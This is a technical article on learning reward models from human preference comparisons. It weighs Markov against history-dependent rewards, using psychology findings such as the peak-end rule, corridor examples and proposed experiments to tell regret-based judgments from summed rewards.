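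The human labels often disagreed with the synthetic ones. In one example, the synthetic label favoured the ant that was closer to the goal, but the human labeler preferred the other ant because the first had flipped over. This shows that the task reward left out something people cared about, but it doesn't show that their preferences depended on history. A Markov reward can penalise a robot for lying on its back, as long as the state records its posture.

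The paper's best evidence for history-dependent reward is a demonstration in which the hopping robot learned to do double backflips from 300 human comparisons. An agent trained with a Markov reward failed to learn them. Kim and colleagues explain that the reward has to depend on the number of rotations, which makes the task much like the one with the door and the alarm.

Both models are now several years old, and it is hard to find a history-dependent reward model from 2025 or 2026 that researchers have tested on human labels. In RLAF, Alinejad and colleagues' method, an automaton replaces the human labeler. One version scores a trajectory by how many subgoals the agent completed in the right order, with a small penalty for the agent's distance from the next subgoal. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses human comparisons and the reasons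 people give for them, but it still aggregates a predicted reward for each step.

### Cold water and good endings

Psychologists have better evidence that people don't simply add up moments. *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) reports an experiment in which 32 male students each went through two unpleasant trials. In the short trial, they held a hand in 14 °C water for 60 seconds. In the long one, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to about 15 °C. The extra 30 seconds were still painful, but less so for most of them. When asked which trial they would repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the long one.

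If every painful second has a negative reward, adding more of them lowers the sum, so nobody who adds up rewards should choose the long trial. In a replication without moment-by-moment ratings, 24 of 37 people chose it. People who had felt more relief were also more likely to choose it. In the first experiment, 17 of the 21 people whose discomfort fell by at least two points on a 14-point scale chose the long trial, while the other 11 split almost evenly.

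Kahneman and colleagues explain this by the peak-end rule, which says that people judge an experience mainly by its most intense moment and its last. A related finding, duration neglect, is that the length of an experience has very little effect on how people judge it. *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes* (Fredrickson and Kahneman, 1993) reports this effect in experiments with pleasant and unpleasant film clips. Some clips were three times as long as others with the same content, but length did not independently predict people's overall ratings.

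Labelers usually judge an agent's behaviour from outside, so studies of observers are especially relevant. Kahneman and colleagues describe one by Varey and Kahneman, in which people read series of discomfort ratings that supposedly came from someone else. They judged the series 2-5-8-4 much less unpleasant than 2-5-8, although the extra rating raises the total discomfort from 15 to 19. It also lowers the average of the peak and the end from 8 to 6. Peak and end together explained 94% of the variation in people's judgments, and duration added only 3%. In a study of colonoscopy patients, doctors' and nurses' judgments of the patients' discomfort followed the same pattern.

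The peak-end rule can be described with either a Markov reward or a history-dependent one. The Markov version puts half the weight on the worst moment and half on the last. The history-dependent version keeps a memory of the worst moment so far, so a rating of 4 after an 8 earns +2 for reducing the average of the worst and latest ratings from 8 to 6. The two descriptions give every series the same total, so overall judgments can't distinguish them. Kim and colleagues cite Kahneman's work as a reason for using unequal weights. Early and colleagues describe the rule as a bias that can affect the overall rating even when the reward at each moment is Markov.

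It isn't clear that an agent should learn such a preference. Kahneman and colleagues call choosing the long trial a mistake, and doubt that anyone would keep a hand in the water after the first minute if offered a dry towel. Early and colleagues leave open whether an agent should aim for a good peak and a good ending or for a good experience throughout, but argue that the reward model must include the bias either way.

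Later research mostly supports the rule. In *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022) combined 174 effect sizes and found a correlation of 0.58 between peak-end scores and overall judgments. Duration had almost no effect. But the average of all the moments predicted judgments about as well as the peak and the end did. This matters for RLHF because the two segments in a comparison normally have the same length, so ranking them by average reward is the same as ranking them by partial return, and duration neglect makes no difference.

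The rule has also failed in some settings. Mah and Bernstein (2019), in *No Peak-End Rule for Simple Positive Experiences Observed in Children and Adults*, followed up an earlier finding that a lesser gift after a good one makes people less satisfied. They ran three experiments with 988 people aged 2 to 97. In the first, people who received a chocolate bar rated their satisfaction at 5.72 out of 7 on average, and those who received the bar and then a lollipop rated theirs at 5.76. The data favoured no peak-end effect over the predicted one by a factor of 12. Simple addition doesn't fit the data well either, because adding a lollipop to the chocolate bar made almost no difference, even though people who received only a lollipop gave an average rating of 4.53.

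People also tend to like sequences that improve. In a 1991 survey by Loewenstein and Sicherman, 83% of respondents preferred a salary that rose from $23,000 to $27,000 over five years to one that fell from $27,000 to $23,000. The totals are the same, and an impatient person should want the larger payments first. Extra weight on later years could explain this preference.

In *Preferences for Sequences of Outcomes*, Loewenstein and Prelec (1993) make a stronger claim. They asked people hypothetical questions about sequences of events, such as dinners at a French and a Greek restaurant. They report that when people see their options as sequences, they don't value the whole as the sum of its parts. Fixed weights can't explain this, for the same reason they can't fully explain the door and the alarm. The paper is therefore the closest psychological support for history-dependent rewards, although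 a plan for several dinners is very different from a three-second clip of a robot.

People may also judge a sequence by what they expect to come after it. Early and colleagues cite research in which people rated past experiences by the states they anticipated as well as those they had observed. A labeler who does this could favour good endings even with an ordinary Markov reward, because a good ending suggests that more reward will follow.

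## When a Markov reward produces answers that look history-dependent

An ordinary Markov reward can seem to depend on history when a labeler looks beyond the end of a segment. If labelers judge by regret and a researcher fits a partial-return model to their answers, the order of events may seem to matter in a way that no reward for single transitions could explain. Whether this happens depends mostly on what the fitted model can express.

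### One formula for both models

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, write partial return and negated regret as the same kind of sum:

$$f(\sigma)=\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} g(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

The per-transition score $g$ is the reward $r$ if labelers judge by partial return, and the optimal advantage $A^*$ if they judge by regret. The logistic formula and the loss are the same in both cases.

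Fitting a partial-return model means finding a function whose sums over segments predict the labelers' answers. Researchers call this function a reward, but the loss doesn't require it to be one. If labelers judge by regret and the model can fit any function of the transition, it can fit $A^*$. Its choice probabilities then match the labelers' for every pair of segments, so no model can have a lower expected loss. Knox and colleagues conclude that such a model learns an approximation of the optimal advantage, which researchers then mistake for the reward.

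Marklund and Van Roy also show that choices based on summed advantages are identical to choices based on partial return with the advantage as the reward. In their version the advantages don't have to come from an optimal policy, so the result also covers the belief-based score, provided that the labeler expects the same policy from the agent in every segment. The equivalence also holds when the labeler has mistaken beliefs about the environment. A labeler who wrongly thinks that a grid wraps around computes advantages for the wrong grid, but each advantage still depends only on one state and one action, so the program can fit it.

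These two papers establish the equivalence, and the following conclusion about misfits is a deduction from their results. If a partial-return model can use any function of $(s,a,s')$ and still fits badly, regret alone can't explain the misfit. This assumes that the program has the full state and enough data, that the logistic formula describes the noise in the answers, and that the labelers have the same goals and beliefs. If only a more restricted model fits badly, the misfit may have nothing to do with history.

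The "enough data" condition can be hard to meet. In the 2023 paper, Knox and colleagues simulated regret-based answers in 30 small grids and fitted a separate number for each state and action. The best action in any state has a true advantage of 0, so the highest fitted number in each state should also be 0. When the data included segments that ran past the end of an episode, these maximums moved closer to 0 as the training sets grew, but not all of them reached it.

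In the Preference Transformer experiments, Kim and colleagues' Markov baseline was a neural network that took the current state and action as input, so in principle it could have fitted $A^*$. If the recorded state was complete, regret can explain the baseline's poor results only if there were too few comparisons for it to learn the advantages, which is quite possible with 100 to 1,000 per dataset. The scores also measure how well the agents performed after training, not how well each model predicted the labelers' answers.

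### The corridor in reverse

In the corridor, segment A visits cells 1, 2 and 3, and segment B visits the same cells in the opposite order. Suppose a program fits a reward $u$ to each cell and sums the rewards over every cell in a segment, as it might over the frames of a video clip. Both totals are $u(1)+u(2)+u(3)$, so the program predicts a 50:50 split whatever numbers it fits. A labeler who judges by regret chooses A 98% of the time. The order of the cells matters to this labeler, so a researcher could easily conclude that the reward depends on history.

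Scoring transitions instead of cells solves the problem. The corridor has seven possible steps, four to the right and three to the left. If each step to the right scores 0 and each step to the left scores −2, segment A scores 0 and segment B scores −4, which gives the correct 98%. These numbers are the optimal advantages, so they also fit every other pair of segments. Scores of +1 and −1 work equally well, because a constant added to every step cancels when the two segments have the same length.

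| What the program can fit | Best prediction for A | Loss per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because the reward stays at −1 per step | 50% | 0.69 |
| Any reward for cells, summed over all the cells in a segment | 50% | 0.69 |
| Any reward for the current cell and the one before it | 98% | 0.09 |
| Any score for transitions | 98% | 0.09 |

A reward that depends on the current cell and the previous one is still Markov, because the two cells are the start and end of a single transition. It can look history-dependent because it fits far better than a reward that depends on the current cell alone. An improvement over a baseline that uses only single states is therefore weak evidence that the reward depends on history. Kim and colleagues give the ant's direction as an example of the long-term context that their model captures in the maze, but a single transition can already show which way the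 ant is moving.

The tie also depends on which cells the program counts. If it counts only the cell the agent enters at each step, A scores $u(2)+u(3)$ and B scores $u(2)+u(1)$, so the program can favour A by giving cell 3 a higher reward than cell 1. If it counts only the cell the agent leaves, it can favour A only by giving cell 1 the higher reward, as though the labeler liked being far from the goal. Neither version can match regret in general. For example, entering cell 2 has an advantage of 0 from the left and −2 from the right, but a reward for entering cells is the same for both steps.

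The comparison with rewards for cells is an illustration of the general argument, not a result from Knox and colleagues.

### Fixed rewards and short lists of features

A researcher who knows the true reward can hold it fixed and check how well partial return predicts people's answers. Knox and colleagues did this in their 2022 study of the delivery task, where they taught participants the rewards and fitted only an overall scale for each preference model. Fixing the reward is a reasonable way to compare partial return with regret, but it prevents partial return from fitting the advantages as if they were rewards. If the comparison had included a history-dependent model, the researchers could have mistaken an effect of regret for history dependence.

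A learned reward can be almost as restricted. Knox and colleagues fitted a reward to the delivery-task answers using a weighted sum of six features. The rewards in this task come from things like the road surface, coins, roadblocks and the destination. A step onto a plain stretch of road has the same features, and so gets the same score, whether it takes the van towards the destination or away from it. The two steps can have very different advantages, and no choice of weights can reproduce that difference.

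The 2022 paper also describes a fully flexible alternative for small environments, with a separate feature for every possible transition. The delivery grid has 100 cells and four actions, so this would mean fitting up to 400 numbers instead of six from 1,812 human answers. The learned reward also couldn't generalise to transitions that appear in no segment. Researchers therefore have good practical reasons to use only a few features, even though doing so makes them more likely to mistake regret for history-dependence.

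### A gate and a deadline

A program that can give every recorded transition its own score may still fail if the recorded state is incomplete. In the example with the door and the alarm, the missing information affected the reward. If labelers judge by regret, the program can fail even when the missing information affects only what the agent can achieve later.

Suppose a gate blocks the last step of the corridor, and a switch in cell 0 opens it as soon as the agent arrives. Every step still has a reward of −1 whether the gate is open or closed, but the best direction depends on the gate. From cell 2 with the gate closed, the agent needs two steps to reach the switch and four more to reach the goal, so its best return is −6. If it steps right first, its best return drops to −8.

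| Step from cell 2 | Advantage with the gate closed | Advantage with the gate open |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 0 | −2 |
| Right | −2 | 0 |

A program that records only the cell number has one score for each step, so it can't fit both columns. If it also records whether the agent has visited cell 0, it can fit them perfectly. The result would look like a history-dependent reward, although the true reward is the same for every step. If labelers judged by partial return, leaving out the gate wouldn't hurt the fit, because all segments of equal length would still tie.

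The obvious remedy is to add the gate to the state. When a program can't observe the missing part of the state, it can estimate it from the history. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) analyses learning from comparisons in this setting. The program maintains a probability distribution over the possible hidden states, and errors in this distribution distort the features that the program sums along each trajectory. The paper bounds this distortion. It assumes that the answers follow the Bradley-Terry model, so it provides no evidence about human labelers. But it illustrates how the history can be needed to infer the current state even when the reward itself is Markov.

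The time remaining is another part of the state that researchers can easily leave out. Suppose the corridor has no gate, but the episode ends after a fixed number of steps even if the agent hasn't reached the goal. With five or more steps left, a step to the left from cell 1 has an advantage of −2, as before. With four steps left, the advantage is −1. With three or fewer, it is 0, because the agent receives the step penalty on every remaining step whichever way it goes.

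A program without a clock has to give this step the same score whenever it occurs. If all segments start at the beginning of an episode, a model with memory can count the steps and will fit better. The better fit would again look like evidence of a history-dependent reward.

Discounting by the labeler can have a similar effect, because it gives the steps in a segment unequal weights. In the 2022 paper, Knox and colleagues suspect that a program would learn better if it discounted the same way the labeler does. They also point out that a labeler's discounting can't be observed, and that people typically don't discount by the constant factor per step that the standard formula assumes.

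### Extra weight on the ending

Regret can also look like unequal weights. Without a deadline or discounting, every two-step segment in the corridor that doesn't stop early at the goal has a partial return of −2. Any difference in regret between two such segments therefore comes from the values of their first and last states:

$$-\text{regret}(\sigma) = -2 + V^*(s_2) - V^*(s_0)$$

Suppose labelers judge segments by regret, adding up the advantages of all the steps with equal weights. If a researcher gives each cell a reward equal to its value $V^*$ and fits a weight for each position in the segment, the best weights are −1 for the first cell, 0 for the middle cell and +1 for the last. These weights would make the labelers seem to ignore the middle of a segment, care a lot about its ending, and count a good starting position against the agent.

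Preference Transformer can't assign a weight of −1, because its weights are positive and add up to 1. But if both segments in every comparison start in the same cell, the value of that cell cancels, and a model that puts all its weight on the last cell predicts the answers exactly. A reader could easily mistake this for the "end" part of the peak-end rule, although these labelers care about the last state only because it determines how much reward the agent can still get.

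Kim and colleagues plotted the weights and rewards that their model gave to two segments from a large maze. The weights rose sharply when the ant turned right to reach the goal and when it flipped over, moments they interpret as critical events. Regret could also explain why the flip stands out. If flipping over ruins the ant's chances of reaching the goal, the action that caused it has a large negative advantage, which would stand out in the sum even if every step had equal weight.

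The turn is harder to explain this way. A correct move has an advantage of zero, however important it is. Its advantage could be positive under the belief-based score if the labeler expected the ant to miss the turn. The learned reward also rose as the ant approached the goal, just as the value of the ant's state would. Two plotted segments are too few to determine whether the labelers judged by regret, but they show that a history-dependent model can pick out moments that also matter for an ordinary Markov reward.

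### The value of the first state

Bootstrapped return behaves differently from regret. To see why, we can write it as a sum over transitions plus one extra term:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} r_t + V(s_n) = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\big[r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\big] + V(s_0)$$

The expression in brackets is a per-transition score, so a flexible partial-return model can fit it. The extra term $V(s_0)$ cancels if both segments start in the same state, but otherwise no per-transition score can, in general, account for it.

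Suppose one agent in the corridor walks from cell 1 to cell 2 and back, and another walks from cell 2 to cell 1 and back. Their segments contain the same two transitions in opposite orders, so every per-transition score rates them equally.

| Score | 1 → 2 → 1 | 2 → 1 → 2 | Prefers 2 → 1 → 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −2 | −2 | 50% |
| Negated regret | −2 | −2 | 50% |
| Bootstrapped return with correct values | −5 | −4 | 73% |

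A labeler who judges by bootstrapped return prefers the agent that ends up closer to the goal. This labeler has a Markov reward and correct beliefs, but a model that scores transitions can't predict the preference, however much data it has. So a misfit that remains under a flexible model doesn't prove that the reward is history-dependent. Segments with a single transition are an exception, because the model can include $V(s_0)$ in the score for that transition.

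Marklund and Van Roy say more generally that a partial-return model can't perfectly match the choice probabilities of labelers who judge by bootstrapped return unless $V$ is zero. Their statement covers all possible pairs of segments, including pairs with different starting states. If a researcher compares only segments with the same starting state, and the program's score can depend on the next state, the formula above shows that an exact fit is possible.

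In the delivery task, people fell between regret and bootstrapped return, giving the value of the first state about half weight. If a labeler in the corridor did the same, half of $V(s_0)$ would be left over. The two segments in the table would score −3.5 and −3, and the labeler would prefer the one that ends in cell 2 about 62% of the time. This preference is weaker than with bootstrapped return, but a per-transition score still can't reproduce it. Fitting a separate function of the starting state might fix this. Marklund and Van Roy mention it as an extension that would let their model also cover change in expected return.

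### A labeler who learns while watching

The scores above assume that the labeler's beliefs stay the same throughout a segment. But people may revise their judgment of the agent's skill as they watch. Earlier moves then affect how they evaluate later ones, so their answers actually depend on history even if the reward is Markov.

Suppose a car drives along an ordinary road and then turns onto either a cliff road or a safe road. The labeler initially thinks the car is equally likely to be skilled or clumsy. On the ordinary road, a skilled car drives straight nine times out of ten and a clumsy one wobbles nine times out of ten. Wobbling doesn't affect the reward, and the car returns to the middle of its lane afterward, so the state at the turn is the same whether or not it wobbled. On the cliff road, a skilled car will get a reward of 10 and a clumsy one will get −10. On the safe road, either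 car gets 0.

After seeing the car drive straight, the labeler thinks there is a 90% chance that it is skilled. The cliff road is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8. After seeing the car wobble, the labeler thinks the chance is 10%.

| What the labeler sees first | Value of taking the cliff road | Value of taking the safe road |
|---|---|---|
| The car drives straight | 8 | 0 |
| The car wobbles | −8 | 0 |

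No per-transition score can produce this table, because in a sum of separate scores, driving straight instead of wobbling would add the same amount whichever road the car then takes. In the table, it adds 16 if the car takes the cliff road and nothing if it takes the safe road. The door and alarm example has the same structure, but there the earlier action changes the reward for opening the door, while here the wobble only changes what the labeler believes about the car.

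The example is hypothetical, but published work supports parts of it. Dandekar and colleagues suggest that labelers' beliefs may reflect how well the agent currently seems to behave. People in their study who had first watched the car drive well gave different answers from those who had watched it drive badly. This shows that people's impressions of an agent can carry over to later comparisons, but not that people revise those impressions within a single segment.

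Marklund and Van Roy propose a similar extension in which a labeler could be uncertain about how the environment works and learn about it from the trajectory. In their grid, for example, a labeler who sees the robot leave on the left and reappear on the right would learn that the grid wraps around. Positions near the left edge would then seem more valuable for the rest of the segment.

A reward model with memory could learn to imitate such inferences if the segment contains the evidence for them. Dandekar and colleagues showed videos before the comparisons, and those videos were not part of any segment, so the model could not learn to imitate inferences drawn from them.

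## Tests that separate the explanations

Since a model with memory can imitate many kinds of labeler, ordinary comparisons may never show which explanation is right. Tests that use pairs of segments for which the explanations predict different answers can help. Four such tests follow from the definitions of the scores. Researchers have tried few of them on people, so most of the numbers here are predictions.

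### One ending, two beginnings

One test uses two beginnings, $b_1$ and $b_2$, that bring the agent to the same state after the same number of steps. Labelers see both beginnings followed by the same ending $e$ and say which of the two segments they prefer. They then compare the two beginnings again with a different shared ending.

If the score is a sum over transitions, the ending adds the same amount to both segments and cancels:

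$$f(b_1e)-f(b_2e)=\sum_{t\in b_1}g(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})-\sum_{t\in b_2}g(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

The right-hand side doesn't contain $e$, so the share of labelers who prefer $b_1$ should be the same for every ending. This holds even if labelers give each position in the segment its own fixed weight. It also holds for bootstrapped return, because the two segments in a pair end in the same state and changing the ending doesn't change where they start. If the share does vary with the ending, that rules out bootstrapped return with fixed beliefs, which a per-transition score's poor fit can't rule out.

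The hallway with the door and the alarm illustrates a failure. As before, opening the door is worth +1 with the alarm off and −1 with it on. Suppose switching the alarm off now gives a reward of −0.5. The agent first either switches the alarm off or waits, then either opens the door or waits.

| Shared ending | Score if the agent first switches the alarm off | Score if it first waits | Prefers switching it off |
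|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the door | 0.5 | −1 | 82% |
| Waits | −0.5 | 0 | 38% |

The preference reverses between the two rows, but an additive score must predict the same percentage in both, and its best prediction is 60%. About 20 independent answers per row would usually be enough to detect an effect this large.

Measurement theorists call this requirement independence. Any additive score must satisfy it, but some non-additive scores do too, so passing the test is weaker evidence for additivity than failing it is against. Loewenstein and Prelec came close to running such a test when they asked people about dinners and found that people don't value a sequence of events as the sum of its parts. Knox and colleagues, Dandekar and colleagues, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did not design their comparisons around shared endings.

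A reversal has at least four possible causes. One is a history-dependent reward, as in the table. Another is an incomplete record of the state. For example, the two beginnings may reach the same recorded state, but in one of them the agent has opened a gate that the record leaves out.

Labelers may also combine ordinary rewards in some way other than simply adding them. Suppose one beginning has rewards of −5 and 0, the other has −3 and −3, and a labeler adds up all the rewards in a segment, then adds the worst one again. With a harmless ending, the scores are −10 and −9, so the labeler chooses the first beginning 27% of the time. If the shared ending contains a reward of −8, that becomes the worst moment of both segments. The extra penalty is then the same for both, and the labeler chooses the first beginning 73% of the time. The peak-end rule alone, with the worst moment as the peak, could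 weaken or remove a preference but not reverse it.

The last cause is that the labeler learns about the agent while watching, like the one who saw the car wobble. The score that Assmus and colleagues propose can fail the test for a similar reason. Its final term assumes that the agent will keep following the policy that produced the segment, and two beginnings may come from different policies.

Comparing segments that end the episode helps narrow down the explanations. A labeler who judges by the agent's final prospects then has no future to estimate, so their choice can't be affected by a hidden gate that changes only later rewards or by a guess about how well the agent will act later. If the reversal persists, a reward with memory or an unusual way of combining rewards becomes more likely.

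In practice the hardest part is getting both beginnings to the same state. A walking robot has to arrive with the same speed and joint angles, and a game with the same number of lives and time remaining. If both segments end in something dramatic, such as a crash, labelers may stop caring about the beginnings and answer almost at random. That would move the percentages towards 50% but wouldn't reverse them, so a reversal is better evidence than a weaker preference. Differences between labelers don't bias the result if the researcher assigns the endings at random, because the average choice probability can't depend on the ending unless some individual's does.

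### The same segments on a different map

The next test keeps both segments fixed and changes something outside them. Labelers' answers should shift if they count what the agent can still achieve, but not if they judge only by what happens inside a segment, whether or not the reward depends on history.

Segment A is the walk from cell 1 to cell 3, and segment B is the walk back. A second version of the corridor has a one-step shortcut from cell 0 to the goal. A third version keeps the shortcut and has a barrier between cell 3 and the goal. Neither change alters any step in A or B, and every step still has a reward of −1.

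| Score | Prefers A: original corridor | With the shortcut | With the shortcut and the barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Negated regret | 98% | 88% | 2% |
| Bootstrapped return with correct values | 88% | 73% | 12% |

With the barrier in place, the agent in segment A walks into a dead end. Cell 3 is now worth −4 and cell 1 is worth −2, so A has a regret of 4 and B a regret of 0.

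Some changes to the map cannot separate the explanations. For example, moving the goal one cell further away lowers the value of every cell by 1, which leaves all regrets unchanged. Before running the experiment, the researcher should calculate how much the new map would change the difference between the two scores.

A shift in labelers' answers is easier to interpret than no shift, because labelers who don't notice the barrier, or who answer from habit, will answer as before even if they normally judge by regret. Having them control the agent on each map before the comparisons, and then testing their understanding, would reduce this risk. A new shortcut could also shift the answers of labelers who don't judge by regret, because it draws attention and they may guess that the researcher wants them to use it. Changing an irrelevant part of the map for a control group would show how large that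 effect is.

The test also assumes that the reward is the same on every map. A reward for "taking the shortest available route" would change with the map. A sum of such rewards would also predict a shift, but only because the reward includes a judgment about the agent's alternatives.

Marklund and Van Roy's example of a grid that may wrap around is a thought-experiment version of this test, but it changes the labeler's beliefs instead of the map. They also point to the 2017 experiments by Christiano and colleagues, where the learned rewards seemed to reflect rewards that labelers anticipated. That fits with labelers looking ahead, but those experiments did not hold the segments fixed while changing what could follow. The closest human evidence comes from Dandekar and colleagues, who found that showing people a video beforehand can change their answers about a car's driving. However, the video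 changed beliefs about the driver, and the roads stayed the same. No published experiment appears to have changed the map around a fixed pair of segments and asked people to compare them again.

### Combining the endings and the maps

Each of these tests has two possible results, so together they sort the explanations into four groups.

| | New map, same answers | New map, different answers |
|---|---|---|
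| New ending, same preference between beginnings | Markov reward, summed within the segment, possibly with fixed weights | Markov reward, judged by regret, change in expected return, bootstrapped return or a belief-based score |
| New ending, different preference between beginnings | Reward with memory, summed within the segment; unrecorded state that affects the reward; peak-end and other non-additive rules | Future value combined with a reward that has memory or with unrecorded state; beliefs about the agent that change during the segment |

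The usual dispute is between the bottom-left and top-right groups, for which the two tests should give opposite results. The bottom-right group is the hardest to interpret because regret and history dependence are compatible. A labeler could judge an agent's decisions by how well they serve a goal that depends on the order of events.

The table also shows why a flexible sequence model's better predictions do little to separate the explanations. In the alarm example, the best additive score has a loss of 0.67 per answer, and a model with memory can reach 0.57. It would also reach 0.57 if a hidden state variable, or beliefs that changed during the segment, had produced the same percentages. Testing the model on held-out answers guards against overfitting but doesn't help tell these explanations apart, because new answers to the same kinds of question are ambiguous in the same way.

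Holding out a whole map is more informative. Suppose labelers judge by regret and a sequence model has learned their answers perfectly in the original corridor. After the barrier goes up, only 2% of labelers choose A, but the model, given only the segments, still predicts 98%. Its loss would be almost 4 per answer, compared with 0.69 for guessing. A regret model with the correct reward and the new map would have a loss of 0.09. If labelers instead summed history-dependent rewards, the sequence model would still predict their answers on the new map and the regret model would not.

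### The best move in every state

If people compare trajectories by regret, the highest fitted score should be the same in every state, because the best action in any state has an optimal advantage of 0. Under partial return, the highest score in a state is the highest immediate reward available there, which usually differs between states.

The plain corridor doesn't work for this test because every step there has the same reward. Suppose instead that cell 2 is muddy and any step out of it has a reward of −3. Moving right is still the best move in every cell. If labelers compare single steps, the best scores in three of the cells are as follows.

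| Cell | Partial return | Negated regret | Bootstrapped return with correct values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0 | −5 |
| 2 (muddy) | −3 | 0 | −4 |
| 3 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

A researcher can check part of this without fitting anything, by asking labelers to compare a step from cell 1 to cell 2 with a step from cell 2 to cell 3. Regret predicts an even split because neither step is a mistake. Partial return predicts that 88% will prefer the first step because it avoids the mud penalty. Bootstrapped return predicts that only 27% will prefer it, because the second step ends closer to the goal.

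Unequal best scores count against regret as Knox and colleagues define it, but not against the belief-based score. A labeler who expects random steps in the plain corridor gives the best move a score of 0 in cell 0, 2 in cell 1, 4 in cell 2 and 6 in cell 3. The score rises because moving right exceeds the labeler's expectations by more in cells where a random agent could lose more expected return by not moving right.

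The check works only if the comparisons determine the fitted scores well enough. Knox and colleagues point out in the 2023 paper that adding a constant to every score leaves the fit unchanged, so the level of the best scores is arbitrary. This doesn't affect the check, which only requires the best scores to equal one another. But other offsets can make it fail. Every two-step segment in the corridor leaves exactly one odd-numbered cell, even if it stops at the goal after one step. A program can therefore add 10 to the score of every step out of an odd-numbered cell without changing any prediction. The best scores would then differ by 10 between neighbouring cells, even though the labelers judged perfectly by regret.

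Comparing single steps from different cells removes this offset. More generally, the comparisons must link the steps out of each state to the steps out of other states. Fitting the model several times from different starting guesses is a practical check. If the fits predict the answers equally well but give different values for the differences between best scores, the data haven't determined those differences.

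Even then, noise can make the best scores unequal. Suppose a state has four equally good actions, and their fitted scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the four scores will be about 1 too high on average, while a state with a single good action has no such bias. Techniques that pull fitted scores towards a common value can instead make unequal scores look equal.

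Even the simulated regret-based answers in the 2023 paper did not produce equal best scores, so a sensible benchmark for human data is the spread in best scores that the same program finds in a simulated dataset of the same size. Knox and colleagues also describe subtracting each state's highest score from all the scores in that state, which forces every best score to 0. Doing this before the test would assume the result it is meant to check. They appear to have checked for equal best scores only in simulated answers, and no published study seems to have tested for them in human ones.

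### Good luck and good decisions

The remaining test needs a stochastic environment, where regret and change in expected return differ. Suppose cell 1 of the plain corridor has a tunnel. Entering it takes one step, and the agent comes out in cell 3 or cell 0 with equal probability. Walking from cell 1 to the goal has a return of −3, and taking the tunnel has an expected return of −3.5, so entering it is a small mistake with a regret of 0.5.

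| Comparison, starting in cell 1 | Partial return | Negated regret | Change in expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers the tunnel ending in cell 3 to the tunnel ending in cell 0 | 50% | 50% | 95% |
| Prefers the tunnel ending in cell 3 to a walk to cell 2 | 50% | 38% | 73% |

In this example, the agent is lucky in where it ends up, not in its immediate reward. If the lucky exit gave an immediate reward, partial return would favour it too, and the test couldn't separate partial return from change in expected return.

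The first row is the cleaner comparison because the agent makes the same decision in both segments. A labeler who judges only the decision has no reason to favour either segment, even if they dislike risk or misjudge whether the tunnel is worth entering. In the second row, a labeler who dislikes tunnels could make the same choice as one who judges by regret.

Knox and colleagues describe a choice between a safe 0 and a gamble with even odds of winning a prize or losing 10, which can be turned into a test by varying the prize. With a prize of 11, gambling is optimal by 0.5, and a labeler who judges by regret prefers a lost gamble to the safe action 62% of the time. With a prize of 9, playing safe is optimal by 0.5, and that labeler prefers the lost gamble only 38% of the time. The two segments look the same in both cases, since the agent loses the gamble and the prize never appears. A labeler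 who judges by change in expected return would almost never prefer the lost gamble, because it is worse by 10 whatever the prize.

These tests work only if labelers understand the odds. If they think the agent picked its exit from the tunnel, they will treat luck as skill. If they are unsure of the odds, a good result may convince them that the tunnel was a good bet, and a labeler who judges by regret will then prefer the lucky segment. Telling labelers the odds and letting them use the tunnel many times beforehand should help.

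Regret predicts indifference between the lucky and unlucky exits, so many labelers should answer "same", but some may press "can't tell" instead. Knox and colleagues and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues both drop "can't tell" answers from their data. Doing so here could remove the very people the regret model describes.

One published experiment on people comes close to this test. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added tunnels with random exits to the delivery grid. Entering a tunnel was optimal far from the destination and a mistake close to it. They tested, with three groups of ten people, whether different wordings could move people towards regret or towards change in expected return, not which score people use by default. Neither wording had a significant effect in the intended direction. Finding the default score would require many comparisons between lucky and unlucky results of the same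 action.

### When the noise isn't logistic

The percentages in these examples rest on the assumption that the logistic formula describes people's errors. If it doesn't, a fitted model can show apparent history dependence even when the labeler only adds up scores.

Suppose each mistake lowers a segment's score by 2, and labelers compare a faultless segment with one that contains mistakes, answering at random 10% of the time. They choose the faultless segment 84% of the time when the other has one mistake, and 93% of the time when it has two. A logistic model that ignores the random answers converts these percentages into score differences of 1.7 and 2.6. The second mistake then seems to lower the score by only about 1, compared with 1.7 for the first. A model with memory could fit this by giving a mistake a smaller penalty when it follows another, although the labelers penalised both equally.

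Allowing for random answers fixes this problem. Christiano and colleagues set the rate at 10%, while Knox and colleagues estimated it from the data in some of their analyses. Other departures from the logistic curve, such as differences in consistency between labelers, may be harder to spot.

The test with shared endings depends least on the shape of the noise. Under an additive score, the two segments differ by the same amount whichever ending they share, so any curve that converts score differences into probabilities gives the same percentage for both endings. If labelers are noisier with one ending, the percentages can differ, but both should still fall on the same side of 50%. Reversals after a change of map also depend little on the shape of the noise.

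Fitted best scores depend much more on the noise. A program learns the gap between two scores from how often labelers choose the lower one, so if labelers never made errors, it would learn only which score is higher. Knox and colleagues consider it undesirable for a method to rely on errors having such a specific structure. Directly comparing two faultless steps avoids this problem because regret predicts a tie with or without noise.

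Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues computed the logistic loss on their human data and also counted how often people chose the segment with the better score. This count is unaffected by the shape of the logistic curve, but it doesn't measure how strong the preferences are, so it can't detect a preference that weakens without reversing.

### Pairs that can't separate the scores

Some common ways of choosing segments make the scores agree for every pair. More data of the same kind doesn't help.

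| Design | What it can't tell apart |
|---|---|
| Deterministic transitions | Negated regret and change in expected return |
| Both segments start in the same state | Change in expected return and bootstrapped return with correct values |
| Both segments start in the same state and end in the same state | Partial return, change in expected return and bootstrapped return |
| Deterministic transitions, same starting state, both segments finish the episode | All four of these scores |
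| Segments with a single step | A reward that remembers earlier steps in the segment and one that doesn't |

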